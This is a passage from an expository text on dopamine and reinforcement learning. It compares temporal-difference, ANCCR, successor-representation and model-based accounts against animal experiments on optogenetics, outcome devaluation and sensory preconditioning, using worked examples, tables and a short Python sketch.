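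The same argument applies to delay. A learner with a discount factor of 0.9 per second values one drop after one second and 1.37 drops after four seconds equally, at 0.9. A learner with a discount factor of 0.5 values them at 0.50 and 0.09, so the two learners together can tell a small reward soon from a larger one later. *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, 2025) reported that individual dopamine neurons in mice discount at different rates, and that a neuron's rate in one task correlated with its rate in another. *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues, 2025) combined the two ideas and found that the neurons jointly represent how much reward may come and when.

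The plain TD model has one value for each signal, and given these results, the single error in the 1997 table is at best a summary of what many different neurons do. Each neuron still appears to follow a TD-like rule with its own settings, so the refinements extend the original hypothesis. They also add adjustable parameters, and a population with enough different settings can fit many results. The correlation across two tasks is useful because it tests a neuron's setting on data that were not used to estimate it.

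### Recordings from 2026

The dopamine signal differs between target regions. Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026), in *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, measured dopamine at several sites at once during classical conditioning. Dopamine release depended mostly on prediction error in the striatum, and more on stimulus intensity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the amygdala. Amo and colleagues had chosen the ventral striatum because dopamine there tends to behave like a prediction error, so their result may not hold elsewhere.

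Even within the striatum, the dopamine signal differs between sites. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales in monkeys* (2026) reports that dopamine varied with reward size at 17 of 37 sites, and was greater for the larger reward at 16 of those 17.

Sands, Batten and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*, measured dopamine in the lining of the nose in healthy volunteers. The volunteers learned about a liquid reward in one task and played a game for money in another. In both, the largest dopamine release moved from the reward to the cue over successive trials, and in the game it adjusted quickly when the size or timing of the reward changed without warning. Showing how closely dopamine release in the nose reflects release in the brain would require recording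 from both together.

### What the match can support

The recordings are good evidence that monkeys and mice have a signal that rises when prospects are better than predicted and falls when they are worse, at the cue as well as at the reward. They don't establish that the signal causes learning. Waelti and colleagues said only that the neurons' responses and the monkeys' learning were correlated, and testing for causation requires experiments that switch dopamine on or off.

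The recordings also don't show which procedure the brain uses. A TD learner with a full trace and a Monte Carlo learner produce the same errors in the example above, but they could store the record of a trial in completely different ways. The likeness between the neurons and the model is striking, as Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) write in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, but it is a likeness between two series of numbers. The formula describes little of what happens in a thirsty monkey when it sees a light and reaches for a lever.

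Schultz and colleagues also simulated a "creature" with two artificial retinas and three units, each of which registered how much of the view was blue, green or red. Blue blocks contained the most reward and red the least. The creature learned the value of each color, using one weight per color, and the change in value as it looked from one place to another served as a TD error that could steer it towards blue. This error follows the formula that fits the monkey's neurons because the programmers wrote that formula in, so we learn nothing else about the creature from the match. Dopamine in a conscious animal follows the TD error, but this doesn't show that a program that computes the error shares any of what makes the animal conscious. That would require evidence that the error contributes to experience, and none of these experiments measured experience.

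## Dopamine manipulations and rival theories

To find out whether dopamine causes learning, an experimenter has to add or remove dopamine activity at a chosen moment and see what the animal learns. Drugs are too slow because their effects far outlast the second or so in which a prediction error should occur. In optogenetics, a virus makes chosen neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, and an implanted optical fibre carries laser light to them. Depending on the protein, the light either activates or silences the neurons, with timing precise to a fraction of a second.

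### Adding an error at the reward

Animals are supposed to learn nothing about a blocked stimulus because the reward causes no prediction error. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, supplied the error artificially. They trained 28 rats to expect sugar water during a sound, then added a flashing lamp to the sound and kept giving sugar water. In one group, one second of laser pulses excited dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, part of the midbrain, whenever a rat received sugar water during the combined trials. A second group received the same pulses but lacked the light-sensitive protein that allows them to excite the neurons. A third group had the protein but received the pulses between trials.

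The next day, Steinberg and colleagues presented the lamp without sugar or laser. On the first test trial, the rats whose neurons had fired at the sugar spent more time at the sugar port than either of the other groups. Over all three test trials, the difference between the groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). Unrewarded tests extinguish responding, which may explain why the effect faded, but the result depends heavily on one trial per rat.

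The TD model predicts this kind of unblocking. If the laser adds 0.5 to the error at the sugar, the first combined trial has an error of 0.5 instead of 0. The sound and the lamp then both gain value until their values total 1.5, which leaves the lamp at 0.25. The same extra 0.5 should also protect a trained sound from extinction, since without sugar the sound's value would settle at 0.5 instead of 0.

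Steinberg and colleagues tested this too, by replacing the sugar with water in one experiment and omitting it in another. Rats that received stimulation when the sugar would usually have come kept responding to the sound more than the control groups did, though less than before extinction. Some of the difference remained a day later, without the laser.

Rats will also poke their noses into a hole to switch on the laser, so the stimulation might have acted as an extra reward rather than a prediction error. The TD equation cannot distinguish these possibilities, because adding 0.5 to r also adds 0.5 to δ. Steinberg and colleagues therefore stimulated the neurons while rats drank one of two equally liked flavours of sugar water. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour, which suggests that the stimulation did not make the sugar more valuable. However, the rats received both sugar and laser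 only when their heads were in the port, so they may have learned partly about that action. *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation frequency* notes that other groups have also used such stimulation as a teaching signal.

### Removing the error at a trained cue

The TD model also depends on the error at the cue. The review *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* describes a 2020 experiment by Maes and colleagues (not the Maes in the dispute over blocking) that removed this error.

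Sixteen rats learned that cue A came before food. In later trials without food, a new cue, either C or D, came before A. On trials with C, a laser silenced dopamine neurons for 2.5 seconds, starting half a second before A. On trials with D, the same laser came at least two minutes after A ended. In the worked example of second-order conditioning, the onset of A produced an error of 0.9, which raised the value of the stimulus before it. If the laser sets that error to zero, C should gain no value. When the rats later encountered C and D alone, they responded less to C than to D.

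This result leaves open whether the burst at A is the prediction of food or the error at A's onset, because silencing it would abolish the error that trains C in either case. A blocking experiment can distinguish the two. If silencing removes A's prediction, the food becomes surprising again and a stimulus added to A should gain strength. If silencing removes only the error, A still predicts the food and blocking should survive.

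The same rats had already taken part in that test. They received food after A with X, with the laser at A's onset, and after A with Y, with the laser between trials. They also received food after a comparison pair, B with Z, in which B had not previously signalled food. They responded equally to X and Y and more to Z, so the laser did not prevent blocking.

The difference between C and D was modest. The reported p-value of 0.03 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. But a separate group of rats that had not been in the blocking test gave the same result, and rats without the light-sensitive protein responded strongly to both C and D. Together with the recordings, this is the best evidence that the burst at a cue acts as an error for whatever came before it.

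### Learning that adds no value

The plain TD model uses the prediction error only to learn how much reward to expect. *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations* (Sharpe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) tested dopamine's role in learning about events without reward. Rats first learned that one neutral cue, A, came before another, X. The experimenters then presented a new cue, C, together with A, and stimulated dopamine neurons when X arrived. The rats should have learned little about C, because A already predicted X. But after the rats later learned that X came before food, C also led them to look for food.

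In the TD model, nothing would link C to X. The stimulation would act as an error in value, so C would become valuable at once. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), from the same line of work, reports three experiments that looked for such value, with and without food in the training. One test was whether rats would work to turn the cue on, as animals generally do for a cue that is valuable in itself. The stimulated cues did not acquire value of their own in any of the experiments, but in all three they became associated with the events that followed them. These model-based associations store what leads to what. The paper argues that earlier stimulation studies generally did not test situations where the brain would have produced an error of its own.

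The TD equation can also predict events other than reward. If r is 1 whenever X is present, whether or not X has any value, then V becomes the discounted amount of X to come, and the same error trains it. In 2018 Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman proposed that dopamine carries errors of this broader kind. A learner would need a separate prediction for each kind of event, and it is unclear how dopamine would keep their errors separate. Steinberg and colleagues noted that dopamine neurons do not seem to distinguish rewards by taste or other sensory properties.

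### A model that learns from rewards backwards

Other theories do without the chain of moment-to-moment predictions. In the PVLV model, which O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues published in 2007, one system (primary value) learns to expect the reward when it is due and cancels the dopamine burst then. The other (learned value) learns what the cue is worth and produces the burst at the cue. The reward trains both systems directly, so the burst at the cue can grow without anything moving across the interval between cue and reward. The model needs some memory of the cue that lasts until the reward, and it does not explain the gradual shift that Amo and colleagues later found.

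*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposed a more radical change, in which animals wait for a reward and then look back in memory for what came before it. This may be easier than tracking what will follow every cue when there are many cues and few rewards. On this view, dopamine signals that an event's causes are worth learning, either because the event matters from the start or because the animal has learned that it causes something that does.

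The central quantity is P(cue ← reward), the share of rewards that came after the cue. The animal still needs P(cue → reward), the chance that the cue will bring a reward, and can work it out with Bayes' rule:

P(cue → reward) = P(cue ← reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

If a tone sounds 100 times and ten drops of sugar water arrive, each after a different tone, then P(cue ← reward) is 1. The ratio of rewards to tones is 0.1, so sugar follows one tone in ten.

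The full model works with rates of events in continuous time. It measures how much more often the cue precedes reward than expected by chance, by subtracting the average strength of the cue's fading memory trace at all times from its average strength at rewards. The model converts this backward measure into a forward one, combines the two into a net contingency, and multiplies that by the reward's value. It then reduces the product for any event that an earlier cue already explains. This gives the adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR, pronounced "anchor"), which dopamine is supposed to track.

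In simulations, ANCCR reproduced much of the older evidence for prediction errors, including blocking, overexpectation, conditioned inhibition and responses to rewards of different sizes and probabilities. Jeong and colleagues therefore designed 11 tests for which the models' predictions differ, and measured dopamine release in the mouse nucleus accumbens core, part of the ventral striatum.

| Test | TD prediction | ANCCR prediction | Dopamine in mice |
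|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar at random times, first experience | Response falls slightly | Response rises | Rose in every mouse |
| Longer wait since the last sugar | Smaller response | Larger response | Larger |
| Learning that a tone precedes sugar by 3 seconds | Dopamine and licking develop together | Dopamine develops first | Developed first |
| Delay lengthened to 9 seconds | Response to tone falls | Little change | No significant change |
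| Old time of sugar after the change | Dip | No dip | No dip |
| Extinction | Response to tone falls to zero as licking stops | Stays positive | Stayed positive |
| Extra sugar without the tone | No change, if the model covers only the trial | Rapid fall | Fell faster than in extinction |
| Second tone during the wait for sugar | Dip | Smaller positive response | Smaller positive response |
| Learning across the gap | Response moves back from sugar to tone | No movement | No movement |
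| Two cues in sequence before sugar | Response to the later cue grows first | Both grow together, then diverge | Grew together, then diverged |
| Dopamine suppressed from the later cue to the sugar | No learning | Slower learning | All mice learned |

The first two results are especially hard for TD to explain. The model's error can't be larger than it is for a completely unexpected reward, yet the response to sugar kept growing. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not have to learn that sugar was good. In the ANCCR model, the response starts low because the estimates of how often sugar comes start low. On the second test, a TD learner might avoid the wrong prediction if it correctly represents that randomly timed sugar is equally likely at every moment. Its error would then be the same after any wait, but this still gives no correlation between wait and response, and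 the mice showed a positive one.

Several other tests depend on choices that the TD rule leaves open. When the delay grows from 3 to 9 seconds, the tone's value falls from 0.73 to 0.39 if γ is 0.9 per second, but only from 0.97 to 0.91 if γ is 0.99. The second tone produces a dip only if it resets the learner's clock. If each tone instead starts its own series of signals in a serial compound, the second tone adds the prediction of another reward and produces a positive error. Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues (2023), in *Dopaminergic prediction errors in the ventral tegmental area reflect a multithreaded predictive model*, likewise treat the usual single chain of moments as a simplifying assumption and propose several parallel threads. A long eligibility trace would explain the absence of a moving response, which is an old difficulty.

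The lag between dopamine and licking is hard to interpret because the TD rule has no term that links value to action. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* criticises the whole Rescorla-Wagner family for this omission. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) point to the same omission in the TD algorithm in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*.

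The suppression test is a stronger challenge because it changes the supposed error directly. Jeong and colleagues confirmed that the laser lowered dopamine release during the wait by about 0.6 times the response to sugar. A long eligibility trace might let the sugar itself train the earlier cue, but the suppression would also create negative errors throughout the wait, which would counteract this training. In the experiment by Maes and colleagues, silencing dopamine neurons at a trained cue did prevent learning about the earlier cue, but no food came at the end of those trials.

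Jeong and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out every representation a TD model might use. They saw this as a weakness of TD, because a theory that allows any representation is hard to test.

### Extra rewards, with and without a warning

*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a contrary result. Mice learned that an odor signalled a reward. Some mice then also received extra rewards without warning, while others received them after a different cue. Licking and the dopamine response to the first odor fell only in the mice whose extra rewards came without warning.

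ANCCR has trouble explaining this difference. If half of all rewards come without the first odor, P(cue ← reward) falls from 1 to 0.5 whether or not another cue signals the extra ones. The traditional definition of contingency, the chance of reward with the cue minus the chance without it, fails for a similar reason.

A TD model can produce the difference if it also learns a value for the time between trials. Suppose a cue starts ten moments before a reward worth 1, so that the cue's value is 0.35 with γ = 0.9. If extra rewards arrive unsignalled between trials, with a 2 per cent chance at each moment, the time between trials acquires a value of 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2. If another cue comes ten moments before each extra reward, the time between trials leads to a cue worth 0.35 instead of directly to a reward, and its value is only about 0.05. The burst at the first cue is the rise in value when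 that cue starts, so unsignalled extra rewards shrink it much more than signalled ones.

This explanation needs fairly steep discounting, because the two values converge as γ approaches 1. But TD explains the unchanged response after the move from 3 to 9 seconds most easily if discounting is shallow. One fixed γ may not fit both experiments, though different tasks might need different values of γ.

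*What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on Qian and colleagues' paper, takes the results as support for TD errors computed from belief states, which are the animal's estimates of which part of the task it is in. Qian and colleagues also trained recurrent neural networks with the TD rule, and the networks developed internal states similar to those in their best hand-built model. This similarity partly answers the objection that modellers can choose any representation they like.

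Neither TD nor ANCCR easily explains a related result in rats. Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, paired two cues with two different foods and also gave one of the foods without a cue. The rats' approach weakened for the cue paired with that food. A plain TD model would predict weaker responses to both cues, because it stores only one value for the time between trials. ANCCR can explain the difference if it counts each food separately, and a TD model would have to do the same.

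### Time between rewards

The TD rule gives the learner a fixed step for each experience, so more pairings in an hour should produce more learning. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that more pairings in an hour did not produce more learning. Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone shortly before a drop of sugar water, for about an hour a day. The groups differed in the time between trials. The last column in the table is that time multiplied by the number of pairings a mouse needed to learn.

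| Time between trials | Pairings a day | Average pairings before licking at the tone | Approximate training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 100 | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 50 | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 11 | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 6 | 8.8 | 88 minutes |

Mice learned about ten times as much from each pairing when the time between trials was ten times as long. Dopamine responses to the tone scaled the same way, emerging after 36 pairings in the 60-second group and 3.6 in the 600-second group. In a separate experiment with shocks, mice needed a third as many pairings when the interval was three times as long. The averages leave out two mice in the 60-second group that showed no evidence of learning, so they may understate how many pairings that group needed.

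Spaced practice has long been known to help, and a Rescorla-Wagner modeller could explain some of the benefit by letting the chamber lose its associative strength during long intervals. But neither rule makes the gain proportional to the interval, and setting the learning rate in proportion to the interval would build the result into the model. Burke and colleagues argue that the retrospective model explains the scaling naturally, since its learning happens at rewards. In the 2022 version, however, Jeong and colleagues assumed that animals set the model's timescale from the time between rewards, so some of the result may follow from that assumption rather than from the theory.

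### Rewards that undo an old association

The models also differ about when an animal unlearns. In TD, a cue loses value when it comes without its reward. In ANCCR, P(cue ← reward) can change only when a reward arrives, so it stays the same during ordinary extinction. Responding still stops because the overall rate of reward is zero. Only rewards that come without the cue can erase the association.

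*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026, preprint) tested this in mice that had learned that two tones, A and B, each brought sugar half the time. One group then heard A alone without sugar until they stopped licking in response. A second group heard A without sugar, mixed with trials in which B still brought sugar. The experimenters extinguished both tones, then restored the sugar. The first group relearned A within a few trials, but the second took as long as it had the first time, and 40 per cent of its mice never relearned A.

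The plain TD model does not predict the rapid relearning, because A's value is zero after extinction and the model keeps no other record of A. Some modellers have added hidden contexts, so that extinction creates a new memory alongside the old one. One such model predicted the difference between the two groups. A third group tested this model against ANCCR. These mice heard A alone for five daily sessions, as the first group had, and only then had sessions with B and sugar. Hidden-context theories predict rapid relearning here, because the memory of A was already protected before those sessions, but the mice relearned A slowly.

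In an optogenetic test of dopamine's causal role, a laser suppressed dopamine neurons for five seconds after each sugar reward on B trials, and the mice later relearned A quickly. Dopamine at a reward appears able to weaken the association with an absent cue, which neither the Rescorla-Wagner rule nor plain TD allows. Other laboratories need to confirm the result, and "erasure" is an inference from slow relearning. A recurrent network trained with the TD rule did not reproduce the results for the first two groups.

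### How much of the TD account stands

The best-supported claims of the TD account are that brief dopamine activity at the reward causes learning about earlier cues, and that activity at a trained cue does the same for the cue before it. But both results also fit other theories. ANCCR gives dopamine at rewards a teaching role, and Jeong and colleagues say that it accounts for the 2020 experiment by Maes and colleagues. The evidence that dopamine acts as a teaching signal is therefore stronger than the evidence that this signal is exactly δ.

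The strongest evidence is against the idea that the dopamine signal teaches only value. Sharpe's rats learned which event would follow a cue without the cue becoming valuable, and Garr's rats kept track of which food had been given free. The experiments also contradict a fixed learning rate per pairing and the assumption that extinction returns a cue to its starting point. A modeller can fix these three problems separately by adding, respectively, predictions for particular events, a learning rate that depends on the interval, and hidden contexts. The first change keeps the same error equation, but the other two add mechanisms that the equation does not explain.

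Much of the remaining dispute is about how models represent stimuli. Models differ on whether dopamine should dip at a second tone, move backwards across a gap or fall when free rewards arrive, depending on how they divide up time, what they assign to the interval between trials and how long their traces last. A fair comparison would fix these choices using one experiment and then predict others with the same settings, as Masset and colleagues did when they measured individual neurons' discount rates in two tasks.

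## Outcome devaluation and sensory preconditioning

The rats in Sharpe and colleagues' dopamine experiments learned which event would follow a cue, although the cue itself gained no value. Two procedures show that animals also do this without laser stimulation: outcome devaluation, in which the experimenter makes the US less desirable after training, and sensory preconditioning, in which the experimenter pairs two neutral stimuli before either has any value. Basic TD learning cannot explain either result, because it stores only one number for each stimulus, with no record of which reward to expect or which events lead to it.

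### Spoiling the food after training

In 1975 Holland and Rescorla trained rats with a tone that came before food pellets, and then devalued the pellets. Some rats ate pellets until they were full, and others received pellets together with high-speed rotation, which causes motion sickness. The comparison rats either went without the extra meal or received the pellets and the rotation at separate times. When the tone sounded again, the rats with devalued food responded less than the comparison rats.

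In 2007 Kerfoot and colleagues, working with Holland, obtained a more striking result by watching rats' mouths. Rats lick and stick out their tongues at tastes they like, and gape at tastes they dislike. The researchers delivered sugar water straight into each rat's mouth through a tube. They later made some of the rats dislike the sugar water by using lithium chloride, a drug that makes rats ill. In the final test, they played the tone while giving the rats plain water.

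| Group | Training | Afterwards, without the tone | Reaction to the tone in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devalued | Tone paired with sugar | Sugar, then illness | Gaping, and no more licking than the control group |
| Maintained | Tone paired with sugar | Sugar and illness on separate days | Strong signs of liking |
| Control | Tone and sugar unpaired | Either treatment | Less liking than the maintained group, less gaping than the devalued group |

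The devalued rats had never gaped at the tone or the sugar before, and they did not taste sugar again after the illness. They can't have been repeating a response learned in training, because that response was licking. The simplest explanation is that the tone made them recall something about the sugar, and the sugar's value to them had changed.

A devaluation test must leave out the devalued food. In 1939 Zener and McCurdy trained dogs with two cues for two flavours of biscuit, then let them eat their fill of one flavour. The dogs responded much less to its cue, but they still got biscuits during the test, so they could have learned then that the biscuit was no longer worth having. *Reward Devaluation Attenuates Cue-Evoked Sucrose Seeking* avoids this problem by testing mice without sugar. The mice heard a clicker with sugar water for 12 sessions, then had free access to either sugar water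 or ordinary chow for four to six days. In the test, the mice that had been drinking sugar water freely visited the dispenser less when the clicker sounded.

### Three ways to store what a tone predicts

Suppose a tone always comes before food worth 1 and γ is 1, so a fully trained learner gives the tone a value of 1. The food's worth then drops to −1 while the tone is absent.

A model-free TD learner stores V(tone) = 1 but not which outcome produced that value. The tone was absent when the food was devalued, so V(tone) is still 1. If the food then follows the tone again, the error is −1 − 1 = −2, and with a learning rate of 0.2 the value falls to 0.6. Further pairings take it to 0.28, 0.02 and −0.18, so the tone's value turns negative only after four pairings. In a test without food, the value would fall from 1 to 0.8 and then 0.64 in both the devalued and maintained groups, and would never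 go below zero. The model therefore predicts no difference between the groups and no gaping.

A model-based learner stores the probability that the tone leads to food, which is 1, and the value of the food, which is also 1. It computes the tone's value when needed, as 1 × 1 = 1. Once the food's value changes to −1, the same calculation gives 1 × (−1) = −1, without any further experience of the tone.

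Between these two is the successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. For each stimulus s, the learner stores a list of the events that it expects to follow, with later events discounted. If M(s, j) is the expected future amount of event j after s, then

V(s) = M(s, 1) × worth(1) + M(s, 2) × worth(2) + …

In the example, M(tone, food) is 1, so the tone's value changes from 1 to −1 as soon as the food's worth does. The learner can acquire M with the TD rule by predicting each event as if it were a reward.

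The two more flexible learners differ when the sequence of events changes. Suppose a tone leads to a light and the light to food, and the experimenter then presents the light alone until it no longer predicts food. A model-based learner lowers the tone's value at once, because it works through the chain one step at a time. In the successor representation, M(tone, food) is a stored total that stays at 1 until the learner meets the tone again.

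### A lever that predicts salt

Kerfoot's rats had tasted the sugar before they fell ill. Robinson and Berridge (2013) removed even that experience in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. Each time a metal lever slid into the cage with its own sound, they infused salt water about three times as salty as the sea into the mouths of 12 rats. A different lever came before sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

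After at least 50 pairings, injections of two drugs put the rats into a state of sodium deficiency, which they had never experienced before. The next day the levers appeared without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared that day, the rats approached it, sniffed it and nibbled it, and they pressed it over ten times more than on any previous day. More than 80 per cent of them also made the mouth movements that indicate liking. Their approaches to the other two levers did not increase. When the salt water returned later that day, the rats liked it, but the lever became no more attractive. Several days after their sodium had returned to normal, they partly resumed avoiding the salt lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

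The result is hard to explain with a model-free learner, because its value for the lever could become positive only after the salt had tasted good. It is also hard to explain with a model-based learner that takes the salt's value from experience, since every taste of the salt had been unpleasant. The learner has to compute the salt's value from the current state of the body, using a simple rule that rats presumably inherit in some form. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models sodium appetite by adding a function to an ordinary reinforcement learner that measures how far the body is from its proper balance. By itself, this function changes the reward when the salt arrives, so a model-free learner would still have to taste the salt after the lever before the lever's value changed.

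Zhang, Berridge and colleagues had proposed a different fix in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Their model keeps the value from TD learning but adds log κ to the learned reward when the animal meets the cue, where κ depends on the state of the brain. In the training state κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so a learned reward of −1 stays at −1. If κ rises to 7.4, log κ is 2 and the reward becomes +1. But the same addition would raise a neutral lever from 0 to 2 and make the sugar lever more attractive, and neither happened. So κ must act only on cues for salt, which requires the animal to have stored that this lever goes with salt. Robinson and Berridge accept this, and hold that the rats needed a memory of the salty sensation but no memory of its ever being good.

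They also mention a possible weakness in the experiment. The rats had already learned to approach a lever for sugar, which may have made it easier for another lever to become attractive, but that would not explain why the neutral lever stayed unattractive. Earlier studies of learned actions had conflicting results. In some, newly sodium-deficient rats did not work for salt until they had tasted it in that state. But Krieckhaus and Wolf found in 1968 that sodium depletion directly increased pressing on a lever that had delivered salt.

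### Pairing two neutral stimuli

Sensory preconditioning uses the same pairings as second-order conditioning in the opposite order. The demonstration usually cited is W. J. Brogden's from 1939. *Temporal integration in Pavlovian appetitive conditioning in rats* (Leising, Sawa and Blaisdell, 2007) sets out the standard account, in which an animal first learns that a tone comes before a light, then that the light comes before food, and the two associations together produce a response to the tone. Gershman discusses a 2016 experiment by Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum in which cue A came before B, and cue C, the control, came before D. Reward then followed B but not D. In the test, A produced more responding and more dopamine activity than C, although neither had ever come before reward.

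A model-free TD learner cannot show sensory preconditioning. During the first phase, r, V(tone) and V(light) are all 0, so the error is 0 and nothing changes. During the second phase, only the light is present, so only the light gains value. At the test, V(tone) is still 0.

In the first phase, the model-based learner learns that the tone leads to the light, even though neither has been paired with food yet. It later learns that the light leads to food. The tone's value is then 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.

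Whether the successor representation explains sensory preconditioning depends on what the modeller counts as having worth. After the first phase, M(tone, light) is 1 and M(tone, food) is 0. The second phase updates the light's list but not the tone's. If the food has the worth, V(tone) = 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, and the learner fails. If the reward instead makes the light itself worth 1, V(tone) is 1. But then spoiling the food when the light is absent would not change the light's worth, and the learner would fail the devaluation test. One remedy is to have the learner replay the tone and the light from memory after the second phase, which would update the tone's list.

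| Learner | What it stores | V(tone) after the food drops from 1 to −1 | V(tone) after sensory preconditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free TD | One value for each stimulus | 1 | 0 |
| Successor representation, no replay | Expected future events, and a worth for each | −1 if food has the worth | 0 if food has the worth, 1 if the light has it |
| Model-based | What leads to what, and a worth for each event | −1 | 1 |

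Gershman explains sensory preconditioning without an explicit record of what leads to what. His Kalman-filter version of TD learning uses the covariance between stimuli, as it does for backward blocking. When the light follows the tone and no reward comes, the learner gets evidence that the tone's value is about γ times the light's. When food later follows the light, the estimated values of both rise. With his starting variances, γ = 0.9, one moment per stimulus and no drift, ten pairings of tone and light followed by ten of light and food leave the light at 0.46 and the tone at 0.38. The light's own value is low because of latent inhibition.

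Unlike forward chaining, the filter also predicts responding to the tone when the light comes before the tone in the first phase. A model-based learner that chains forward stores that the light leads to the tone and that the tone leads to nothing, so it gives the tone a value of 0, while the filter gives it 0.28. Ward-Robinson and Hall ran this backward version in 1996 and found substantial responding to the tone. A model-based learner could produce the same result if it also recorded what came before each event.

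These accounts differ in whether the tone gains its value at the test or earlier, while the animal learns about the light. People may do either. In a 1947 experiment by Brogden, some participants said they responded to the untrained stimulus because it reminded them of the trained one. Others claimed, wrongly, that it had itself come before the US. But the filter would not explain the salt experiment, because the rats met neither the lever nor the salt between training and test, so the learner had no error to learn from.

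### Five lines of code

In Python, a common programming language, the model-based learner needs about five lines beyond the lists that set it up:

```python
def learn(now, after):
    for e in events:
        follows[now][e] += 0.2 * ((e == after) - follows[now][e])

def value(now):
    return sum(p * (worth[e] + value(e)) for e, p in follows[now].items() if p > 0)
```

The first function runs each time one event follows another. It moves the stored probability of the event that happened a fifth of the way towards 1 and the probabilities of all the others a fifth of the way towards 0, which is the Rescorla-Wagner rule applied separately to each possible next event. The second function adds up the worth of everything that is expected to follow. If the tone comes before the light 20 times, and the light then comes before food 20 times, the tone's value is 0.98. Changing the food's worth from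 1 to −1 makes the tone's value −0.98 the next time the program computes it.

The program handles only one event at a time, and its second function would never finish if the events formed a loop. The programmer has to supply the list of events and enter each change of worth by hand, whereas Kerfoot's rats worked out from one illness that the sugar was now bad. Still, Birch and colleagues tie the fifth feature of unlimited associative learning to outcome devaluation, and in this simple form it takes very little code.

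### Where animals don't adjust

Animals do not consistently behave like this program. In 1933 Tolman trained rats to pass through one of two curtains to reach a food box, then placed them directly in the box and shocked them. When he put them back at the start, every rat ran straight into the box again. Later experiments more often found that devaluation changed behavior, but the effects on approach are often small. In a dozen experiments from Holland's laboratory, rats ate almost none of the devalued food, yet many of them still put their heads into the food cup when the cue for that food came on.

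A single weighted average of a stored and a computed value can explain why devaluation has a partial effect, but not why it changes some responses and leaves others intact. If the stored value of 1 counts for 60 per cent and the computed value of −1 for 40 per cent, the result is 0.2, which is lower than before but still positive. When Holland, Lasseter and Agarwal spoiled sugar water for rats in 2008, the same animals gaped at its cue and kept visiting the cup. A value low enough to cause gaping should have kept them away. In another of Holland's experiments, devaluation reduced the rats' ordinary lever pressing for a food, but the food's cue still boosted their pressing by as much as before.

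*On the origin of the reward function* (2025) describes a second-order conditioning experiment by Rescorla in which animals learned that a visual cue came before food and then that a tone came before the visual cue. After the experimenter devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the visual cue but continued to respond to the tone. Holland and Rescorla had found in 1975 that devaluation did not affect responding to a tone trained by second-order conditioning. A model-based learner should respond less to both cues, and a model-free learner should respond to both as before. A mixed learner could match the result if it computed the visual cue's value from the food's current value and used that value to train a stored value for the tone.

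Lever pressing can also become a habit that no longer depends on the food's value. *Stimulus control of habits* reports that rats trained to press for sugar pellets were insensitive to devaluation after the pellets had been followed by illness on three days. Extended practice is often thought to produce such habits, but Holland found that classically conditioned responses were at least as sensitive to devaluation after long training as after short training.

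In 1981 Holland taught rats that each of two sounds signalled a different flavour of food, then made them ill after one of the sounds, with no food present. The rats developed a mild dislike of the flavour signalled by that sound. None of the three learners would acquire this dislike, because they change the value of an event only when it occurs. Later experiments found the effect after 16 to 24 pairings of sound and food but not after 40 or more, although other rats still passed the ordinary devaluation test after 160. Holland suggested that a cue evokes much of the perception of the food early in training and less of it after long practice.

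Brain damage can also affect these abilities separately. Johnson, Gallagher and Holland (2009), in *The Basolateral Amygdala Is Critical to the Expression of Pavlovian and Instrumental*, describe evidence that damage to the basolateral amygdala, a region important for emotional learning, makes animals worse at adjusting to devaluation by either satiation or illness. Parkes and Westbrook (2010), in *The basolateral amygdala is critical for the acquisition and extinction of associations*, found that rats need this region to link a neutral stimulus to a learned danger signal but not to link two neutral stimuli. In a 2012 experiment by Jones and colleagues that Gershman cites, damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, abolished sensory preconditioning but left first-order conditioning intact. The program uses one table of probabilities for both tests, but these results suggest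 that a rat's brain does not store everything a model-based learner needs in one place.

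## Compound stimuli and networks that learn their own representations

Like the five-line program, the Rescorla-Wagner and TD models start with a list of events that a person has chosen, with one input for the tone and another for the light. An animal has to learn for itself which sights and sounds belong together. This matters most when a combination of stimuli means something different from its parts, because a list of separate stimuli leaves out the combination the animal has to learn about.

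### A problem that no sum can solve

In negative patterning, food follows stimulus A alone and stimulus B alone, but never the two together. An animal that has learned this responds to either stimulus alone but not to both together.

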